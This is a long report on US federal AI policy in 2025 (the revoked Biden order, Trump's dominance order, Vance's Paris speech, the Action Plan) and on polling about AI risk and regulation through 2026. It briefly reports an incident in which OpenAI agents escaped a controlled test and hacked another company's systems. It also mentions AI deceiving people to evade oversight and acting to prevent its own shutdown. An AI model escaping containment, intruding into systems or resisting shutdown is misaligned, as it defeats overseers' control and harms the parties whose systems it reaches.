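# American public opinion on AI risk and the federal government's pursuit of AI dominance

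## The federal government's AI policy in 2025: dominance, few rules and the China race

Since January 2025, the United States government's declared policy has been to keep the country ahead of all others in artificial intelligence (AI) through fast development, large-scale building and few rules for the companies that make it. It can fairly be called the "dominance policy", because President Donald Trump used the word "dominance" in the executive order on AI that he signed three days into his second term. Over the same period, pollsters have found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats worry about AI and favour safety rules, even if those rules slow development somewhat.

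The apparent gap between public opinion and federal AI policy is real only where the polls and the policy concern the same thing. Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass harm because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, say) or because humans lose control of it. But people also use "AI safety" to refer to privacy, fraud and jobs. A cashier who fears that software will take her job is not yet disagreeing with an official who refuses to make companies test their models for biological-weapons risks, because they are concerned with different issues.

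The main texts of the federal government's AI policy in 2025 were an executive order in January, a speech by Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February, and a long Action Plan in July. All three are easier to understand alongside President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on the day he took office.

### The Biden order and the January 2025 order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

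Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Most of the actions were administrative work (guidelines, studies, pilot projects). They were spread over eight principles, with safety and security first and one each for workers, civil rights and privacy.

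In 2023 Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government if they were building "dual-use foundation models". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition included three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, which is loss of control.

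Companies had to report their training plans, their measures to prevent theft of the model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests a company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

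That section required a company to tell the government about an alarming test result but gave officials no power to stop the release. Washington had no AI licensing system to dismantle in 2025.

Trump revoked the order in a separate order on 20 January 2025, according to a statutory note reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which takes up just over a page in the Federal Register (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

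Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI.

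The only fault in AI systems that Trump's order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, privacy or jobs, and it puts nothing in place of the reporting duty. It also does not mention China, which is a little surprising given how much of the later case rests on it. These omissions should not be given too much weight, because nobody would expect much detail in a one-page order that commissions a plan. But the order requires agencies to judge earlier safety work by whether it obstructs dominance, and gives them no other test to weigh against that one.

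### Vance in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 was part of a series that began as a way to get world leaders to talk about AI safety. Shivaram (2025) and colleagues at NPR reported that by then the series was becoming less and less about safety. Vance sped up this shift, telling delegates in the opening minute of his speech that he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

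Vance made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship; and the administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path". None concerned catastrophic risk. The closest he came to that subject was in a passage about energy, where he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

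He also argued that those who demand regulation most aggressively are very often companies that already lead the market, and that politicians should ask who benefits when such a company requests a safety rule. This is a respectable argument, and it doesn't depend on China. A large firm can pay for compliance staff that a start-up cannot afford, so a rule that burdens both may still give the large firm an advantage. But the argument can't settle whether a danger is real, since a company may have a selfish motive for giving a true warning.

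Vance did name some dangers. He told the summit that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would block such efforts. He also worried about "massive players" using AI to control what people think. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons of that kind, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He then added a caveat that summaries of the speech tend to omit, saying that none of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

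Vance treated the warnings of catastrophe as a distraction, and sometimes as a self-interested one, but he never claimed they were false. Accordingly, the United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, though more than 60 nations did (Associated Press, 2025). Supporters heard a change of principle in the speech. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict a technology until somebody has shown it to be safe. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", which means building first and dealing with harms as they arise. That approach may not suit catastrophic risk, because it relies on harms being small enough to learn from.

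### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Its cover title is "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who handled national security affairs, signed it. *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, counts over 90 federal actions in the plan, under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They do not have the force of law, and another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, described them as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025).

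Much of the Plan aims to remove obstacles to AI. The White House proposed to ask businesses which federal rules hold AI back, and to have every agency revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily. It also wanted to review consumer-protection investigations begun under Biden, in case they burdened AI. Data centres would get sites on federal land and exemptions from environmental review. American firms would export whole packages of chips, models and software to allies, while tighter export controls would keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from adversaries.

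State governments get a careful paragraph. Lawyers use the word preemption for a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, and the Plan stops short of that. It would have agencies look at a state's AI rules before awarding discretionary money for AI, and limit the money if the rules might make it less effective. But the White House also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, without explaining who decides which laws are prudent. (Trump went further against state laws with an order in December 2025.)

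The administration was willing to put conditions on AI companies where it cared about the outcome, so "few rules" describes its policy better than "no rules". Those conditions included export controls and a proposal that the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". One expert in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI action plan* called that provision "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document mostly about removing regulations.

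It also cared about some risks. The introduction promises to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". Later pages give that some substance:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
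- The Pentagon's research agency would lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on AI control, and on robustness, which means a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail.
- Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers who screen orders and verify customers, to keep dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands.
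- Agencies would add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyber incidents.

The administration did show some concern for safety in 2025. The AI Action Plan's passage on interpretability says that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was pleased with much of this. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists the proposals the group had shared with the administration, including those on incident response, interpretability and national-security testing. In a longer analysis, ARI praised "forward-thinking policies that increase oversight" but feared that the funding conditions on states would split Republicans.

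Two details qualify the praise. The first is that the White House justified studying interpretability on grounds of reliability. It argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so understanding them better will let the United States use them more fully. This reasoning supports the same laboratory work that a person worried about loss of control would want, but it gives less support to slowing down or to holding back a model that nobody understands.

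The Plan also leaves testing voluntary. CAISI would test frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but developers have no duty to take part or to report what their own tests find. For laboratories that order synthetic DNA, by contrast, the White House asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so its officials evidently understood the weakness of voluntary schemes.

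The Plan also doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), the prospect that alarms many of the people who warn of catastrophe. A commentator in Insurance Journal (2025) called this omission a key issue. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, applauded the cuts in red tape but also listed "high-stakes gaps" where risks might call for more federal involvement, starting with how little anyone understands about how models behave. Harsher critics, in a statement that Good Morning America carried, accused the administration of putting "corporate profits over public safety". That charge is too sweeping as a description of the text, which includes items on testing and biosecurity, but it is more accurate about compulsory duties for AI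 companies, since the text contains none.

Sacks was the official most closely identified with the policy. In his statement at the launch, reprinted in Mondaq's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, he warned of one kind of misuse, saying the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Like Vance's remarks on censorship, the word "Orwellian" points to surveillance and control over what people may think or read. The concern is that governments and companies could hold too much power over citizens through AI. Sacks did not mention the risk of humans losing control of AI itself.

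### The race argument

Behind all these texts lies one argument, which officials seldom set out from end to end. Put together from their statements, it goes like this:

1. AI will decide which countries lead in economic and military power.
2. China is a close rival, and will use AI against American interests.
3. Rules slow developers down.
4. So rules on AI developers put the country in danger.

Sacks stated the first step in almost those words at the launch, and Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". Ford (2025), summarising the Plan for the legal publication Lawfare in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote that it treats AI dominance over China as the foundation of national security. This first step is hard to dispute if one accepts that AI may become as important as the people who warn about it believe, and, oddly, both camps in the debate need it.

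For the second step, Vance pointed out in another speech that the United States builds about five commercial ships a year, 0.1 per cent of the world's total, while China builds more than all other countries combined. He thought it obvious that such a government would not pass up the chance to use AI against its rivals. In that speech too, he added that "there are concerns". His argument is about China's intentions and industrial capacity. So is the Plan's, in which the White House contrasted an American power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's rapid expansion of its grid. On AI itself, the White House wrote that America leads the world in models, computing hardware and data centres, but it did not estimate how far behind China was. A country with more electricity may well catch up, so the inference isn't foolish, though it supports building power plants much better than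 it supports dropping a duty to report test results.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence for that step comes largely from Europe. Vance told the Paris summit that smaller firms face endless compliance costs under the European Union's privacy law, and that some simply block European users. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028. Those examples concern broad laws that reach firms of every size. Biden's reporting duty reached only companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power, or building very large computing clusters, and neither Vance nor the White House tried to estimate what it had cost them. The White House was more worried about the rules that might follow than about the reporting itself. It objected in the Plan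 that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

In the Plan, the White House blamed the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and other large organisations on complex regulation, but also on distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some rules would speed up adoption.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that delay is more dangerous than whatever the rules would have prevented. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero can easily accept this, but someone who puts it at a few per cent can't, because a country may gain nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. None of the 2025 texts compares the two dangers. The closest is the passage on interpretability, where safety research helps America win because armies need machines that behave predictably. On that reasoning, a person could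 believe everything in them about China and still want compulsory testing. The race argument rules out slow or clumsy regulation but not all regulation, as some of the administration's own steps in 2026 would suggest.

### What a poll would have to ask

With the policy laid out, it is easier to see which polling questions could reveal a gap and which could not.

Vance told the Paris summit that AI "will never replace human beings", and the White House promised that it would complement Americans' work. Yet the Plan also includes money to retrain people whose jobs AI displaces, and a research hub at the Labor Department to study the effects. People who fear for their jobs disagree with the officials' forecast, and perhaps with the size of the remedy, but nobody in the administration called workers' jobs unimportant. The public and the administration may agree on sexual deepfakes, since Trump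 had signed a law against them before the Plan came out. Biden gave privacy a principle of its own, while in the Plan it appears mostly in passing, in connection with government datasets and purchasing. A majority for stronger privacy rules could well be at odds with the dominance policy, but it would not show what people think about catastrophic risk.

Public opinion can be compared with federal policy most directly on whether the government should require developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and to report the results or show that a model is safe before releasing it. Biden required the reporting. Trump cancelled that requirement and in 2025 proposed only voluntary testing. Poll questions about such requirements measure opinion on the policy itself, and they do so better if they mention China and that the requirements could slow development. Answers about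 whether people are "concerned about AI" don't show whether they support the requirements, because a person can be very concerned and conclude that America had better develop the technology first.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Some use a probability panel, recruited by random sampling so that the results can represent the whole population within a known margin of error. Others use an opt-in panel of volunteers and weight the answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but it is less effective at correcting for other differences between people who volunteer for online surveys and people who don't, which may include their views of technology.

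Another factor is salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Respondents can agree with a safety rule without giving anything up. If they choose candidates based on grocery prices, an official can reject the rule without losing their votes.

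## What polls find when they ask directly about AI risk and regulation

The simplest polls on AI ask whether the government has done enough about AI, or whether AI is moving too fast, without mentioning any tradeoffs. The answers show which way opinion leans, and pollsters have repeated some of these questions often enough to show whether opinion has changed since Trump returned to office.

### Opinion before the change of administration

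The fullest early evidence comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington. Pew interviewed 5,410 adults from its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, between 12 and 18 August 2024. This was before the November election, when Biden was still president and his reporting rule was in force, so the results are not a verdict on Trump's AI policy, even though Pew published them in April 2025.

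Pew asked Americans whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About six in ten said not far enough. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* gives the split as 58 per cent to 21, but wrongly describes the answers as a judgement on what the government had already done. Respondents were guessing what a future government would do, without yet knowing who would be in it.

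*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a companion chapter by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), reports that 64 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans feared weak regulation. (Pew, like most of the pollsters below, counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.) Most Republicans held this view before there was a dominance policy, so the gap between the public and the administration can't simply be a reaction against Trump.

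Between August and October 2024, Pew asked many of the same questions of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. It found them by compiling a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The results describe only the experts who replied, because there is no census of AI experts to weight the sample against.

| Share who ... (per cent) | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
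| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| are more concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24 | 76 |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| fear that regulation will not go far enough | 58 | 56 |
| have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 62 | 53 |
| have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59 | 55 |

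The public and the experts differ widely in the top half of the table, but they are only two points apart on regulation. The experts understood AI and mostly liked it, yet they feared lax regulation about as often as the public did, which suggests that the public doesn't want rules only because it fears something it doesn't understand. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, against 39 per cent of those in private business, so the overall expert figure for that question depends on how many of each replied. The two kinds of expert held similar views on the government's ability to regulate.

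The public's lack of confidence in government makes its support for regulation harder to interpret. Since 58 per cent feared that regulation would fall short and 62 per cent doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, at least a fifth of adults must have held both views. Somebody who thinks officials are incompetent will expect them to do too little, but may not want a new agency. Reading the 58 per cent as a request for one goes beyond what Pew asked.

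### What people are worried about

In 2024, Pew found that 66 per cent of adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The figures were 57 per cent for a loss of connection between people, 56 per cent for lost jobs and 55 per cent for biased decisions. Most adults were also highly concerned about impersonation and the misuse of personal data. Experts were as concerned as the public about bias and slightly more concerned about inaccurate information (70 per cent), but only 25 per cent of them were highly concerned about jobs.

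The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people what impact they expected AI to have over ten years in each of 13 areas, which it divided between two surveys in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 69 per cent expected a negative impact on privacy and data security, the highest share for any area. Children's safety online followed at 61 per cent, then jobs at 58 and the accuracy of news at 51. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm (57 per cent to 16).

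One of the 13 areas, "U.S. competition with China", bears directly on the race argument. Only 5 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on it, 43 per cent expected a negative one, and 30 per cent weren't sure. Republicans were no more hopeful than Democrats. The answers are hard to interpret, since a negative impact could mean a lost lead or a more dangerous rivalry. Still, the administration presents AI as how America will stay ahead, and very few people had that in mind when they answered.

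Neither Pew's list nor Annenberg's included weapons or loss of control, so a respondent worried about engineered pandemics had no way to say so. Polls like these can't measure how many people fear a catastrophe unless they ask about it directly.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of adults in a September 2026 national poll were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38 per cent "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat". Eighteen months earlier, YouGov found 37 per cent concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. These results don't show that concern doubled, because the pollsters used different samples and "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "the end of the human race". The "very concerned" figure is probably the better guide to how many people take the danger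 seriously, though this relies on a guess about what respondents meant by "very".

Quinnipiac then asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI, and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. The administration's 2025 plans did more to address human misuse than loss of control, for which they proposed little beyond research.

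"Control" can mean different things to people answering a poll. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. They may have been thinking of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, or of a doctor who ought to check the computer's diagnosis. A CNN poll conducted by SSRS in September 2026 was less open to the second interpretation because it asked about AI surpassing human intelligence. *AI ANXIETY*, an article about the poll on the Orthodox Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, reports that nearly nine in ten adults were more concerned than excited that this could eventually happen, and three-quarters said the growth of AI left them more fearful than hopeful.

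The same person often has more than one of these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said in the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that his first worry was jobs, including his own. He described self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night, and also brought up "The Terminator".

### The Future of Life Institute survey

Few pollsters before 2026 asked about systems more capable than people. The main exception is a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) accused many leading AI companies of hampering efforts to create guardrails and called the results a "clear mandate" for caution. The sponsor's view is a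 reason to look closely at how the questions were developed, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), states that the firm selected all respondents at random and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. The report does not explain how the panel recruited its members, so the sample deserves less trust than Pew's.

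Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of system. "Expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental work. Both descriptions fairly noted that there was controversy, with some people claiming benefits and others risks. The second also said that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents read this contested and alarming forecast just before giving their opinion.

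Sixty-four per cent then said that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. For expert-level AI the figure was 57 per cent. Only 5 per cent wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible. Few people would reject the condition "until it is proven safe". The 30 per cent who said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI are more telling, because they passed over that moderate option. For expert-level AI, 17 per cent said never.

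The Institute reported extinction among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, but only five percentage points separated the highest and lowest of the six risks of superhuman AI it asked about. Possible extinction and systems becoming impossible to control were each called a good reason not to develop it by 66 per cent, and power concentrating in whoever builds it by 65 per cent. The lowest, a transformation of human society and values, scored 61 per cent. Differences that small seem to reflect a general unease about whatever risks the firm listed more than a ranking of dangers. Of the same respondents, 67 per cent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to go ahead, and 59 per cent said the same of competing with other countries.

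Respondents seem to have been agreeable about policy as well. Nearly three-quarters (73 per cent) supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least 37 per cent supported both. A person could want a pause first and regulated development afterwards. The answers from respondents who worked in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, but 52 per cent of them supported *unrestricted* development, so some must have endorsed both. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. It inflates support for every policy that a pollster asks about separately.

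The firm also gave respondents a 16-item quiz on AI. Among the quarter who scored highest, 71 per cent opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45 per cent of those who scored lowest. The Institute took this to mean that knowledge leads people to want tighter safeguards. But the quiz marked as correct the claims that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Those answers may well be right, but worried people would also tend to give them, so the quiz partly measured worry, and the gap in opposition partly reflects that.

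Annenberg's surveys are better evidence on this point because they compare people by how much they use AI and what they expect of it, without using a quiz. In summer 2026, 63 per cent of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in the spring, even among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43 per cent said the government had done too little. Heavy users and optimists are less likely to want more regulation, but many still do.

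### Whether opinion has moved

By 2026, many polls showed that Americans were uneasy about AI. A difference between two pollsters' figures may come only from the wording or the sample rather than from rising alarm, so the table below includes only questions that the same pollster asked at least twice.

| Pollster and answer (per cent) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 (Aug 2024) | 50 (June 2025) |
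| Pew: little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62 (Aug 2024) | 67 (Feb 2026) |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies | 59 (Aug 2024) | 59 (Feb 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44 (Apr 2025) | 55 (Mar 2026), 53 (Sept 2026) |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68 (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39 (June–July 2026) |
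| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in own area | 49 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61 (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36 (Aug 2026) | 39 (Sept 2026) |

In Pew's oldest series, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to about half by 2023, and it has stayed there. The share did not change visibly in the first months of the dominance policy.

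Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows the clearest shift in how people judge AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose 11 points. The share expecting more good fell from 38 per cent to 34, and the share with no opinion fell from 18 per cent to 11, so much of the shift seems to have come from people making up their minds. The share expecting harm to education rose from 54 per cent to 64.

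The next six months were full of bad news about AI. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears for humanity. Yet Quinnipiac's figure for its question about day-to-day life was 53 per cent in late September, about where it had been in March. That question may not capture fear of a distant catastrophe. Quinnipiac's question about human survival might have shown an effect, but the release gives no earlier result for comparison.

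Annenberg's design is the strongest of the group, because 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 people in its second survey had also answered the first. Respondents were asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well) ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Among only the people who answered both surveys, the share rose by 3.4 points, which was also consistent with no change. A large majority therefore thinks the government has done too little, but these data don't establish that the majority is growing.

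Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points, far beyond sampling error. Views on AI as a whole changed much less, and the share expecting AI to be bad for the country, if anything, fell slightly.

The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was also small. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 39 per cent saw AI as a negative influence on society in September, up 3 points in a month and the largest share since the series began in March. With 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, that rise may be noise. Only 11 per cent called AI a positive influence, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer. This qualifies the poll's headline figure, that 73 per cent worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, since many people evidently find it easier to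 doubt the companies than to judge the technology.

Polls on the speed of AI development show less of a trend, but they agree more closely on how many Americans think it is too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Pew's 5,119 respondents in February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. Early in the year, Fox News found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its own probability panel between 24 and 28 September, and 64 per cent said "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These pollsters worded the question differently and drew different samples, so the one-point difference between Pew and AP-NORC isn't evidence that opinion stayed the same between their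 polls. But because all three found similar majorities despite those differences, a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain the result.

Americans who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reached the same conclusion from its own September poll. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent bad. By then leaders of the big AI companies had called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of respondents had followed that news, so some of the 55 per cent may have been agreeing with the industry.

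The demand for federal action looks just as broad. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) released three months into Trump's term, Americans said by 69 per cent to 15 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead, 52 per cent named the federal government and 15 per cent the states, though a third weren't sure.

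None of these questions defines "regulation". Privacy and children's safety top Annenberg's list of expected harms, so much of the majority probably has rules on those issues in mind. Counting all of Annenberg's 68 per cent as opponents of voluntary testing for frontier models would be a mistake, because most of them may never have heard of that policy.

AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and 31 per cent approved. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that the president was letting companies do whatever they want, and many others presumably agree with her. But answers to a question about a president's handling of an issue also reflect what people think of the president, and Democrats who disapprove of Trump on most subjects will disapprove of him on this one.

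### Whether the issue is becoming partisan

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2023, 59 per cent of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republican concern had fallen since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen from 31 per cent in 2021. Given these trends, Democrats will probably become the more worried party.

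The presidency has a clearer effect on trust in regulators. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Overall, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not, but trust was higher among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (36 per cent). More Democrats trusted the European Union (54 per cent) than their own country.

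Pew asked an identically worded question about confidence in the government under both presidents, and the gap between the parties reversed. Under Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. People seem to have answered largely according to who was in charge, though most Republicans still doubted the government's ability with their own party in office.

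The change in views of companies is more interesting, because no election replaced the people who run them. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly. Eighteen months later, Gottfried and colleagues found that 53 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats doubted it. The national figure stayed at 59 per cent, so it did not show the 12-point gap that had opened between the parties. This is the best evidence so far that attitudes to AI itself, and not only to the government, have started to follow party lines.

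Support for regulation also differs by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little. That 22-point gap is much wider than the 9 points Pew found in 2024, but Pew had asked about a future government, while Annenberg asked people to judge the existing one, which gave Democrats an extra reason to complain. In Annenberg's spring survey the gap was 24 points, with 53 per cent of Republicans saying "too little". The 5-point rise among Republicans is too small to be sure of with about 500 of them in each survey, but it isn't a sign that they are rallying to the administration's side.

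Among Republicans, 31 per cent said the government had done about the right amount to regulate AI, and 9 per cent said it had done too much. Among Democrats, 8 per cent said too much. So few people in either party share the belief behind Trump's order of January 2025, that government rules were holding AI back. But the administration can count on sympathy from more than that 9 per cent of Republicans, because the 31 per cent who were content with the amount of regulation in mid-2026 were content with very little. Together, the two groups make up 40 per cent of Republicans who weren't asking for more.

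Polls disagree on how far apart the parties are over the speed of AI development. In AP-NORC's September survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, again a gap of 22 points. But in a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points, with 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, as Trump argued against a slowdown, saying China would gain. Or the difference may come from how the polls were done. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and AP-NORC asked about AI development "in the U.S.", which could make Republicans think of the race with China. The 22-point gap on speed comes from a single survey, so it is plausible but unproven that Republicans are following Trump on this. AP-NORC would have to repeat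 its question to settle the matter.

In AP-NORC's other questions, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats to stress environmental harm. So Republican voters care more than Democrats about the administration's main argument, but that hasn't made them less supportive of human control.

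To measure how partisan AI had become compared with other issues, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight; immigration, inflation and the economy produced gaps of 75 or 76 points. AI also drew the most answers of "about the same", at 24 per cent. Neither party had gained much from the issue by late September, when 23 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

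## How support holds up against trade-offs, counter-arguments and changes of wording

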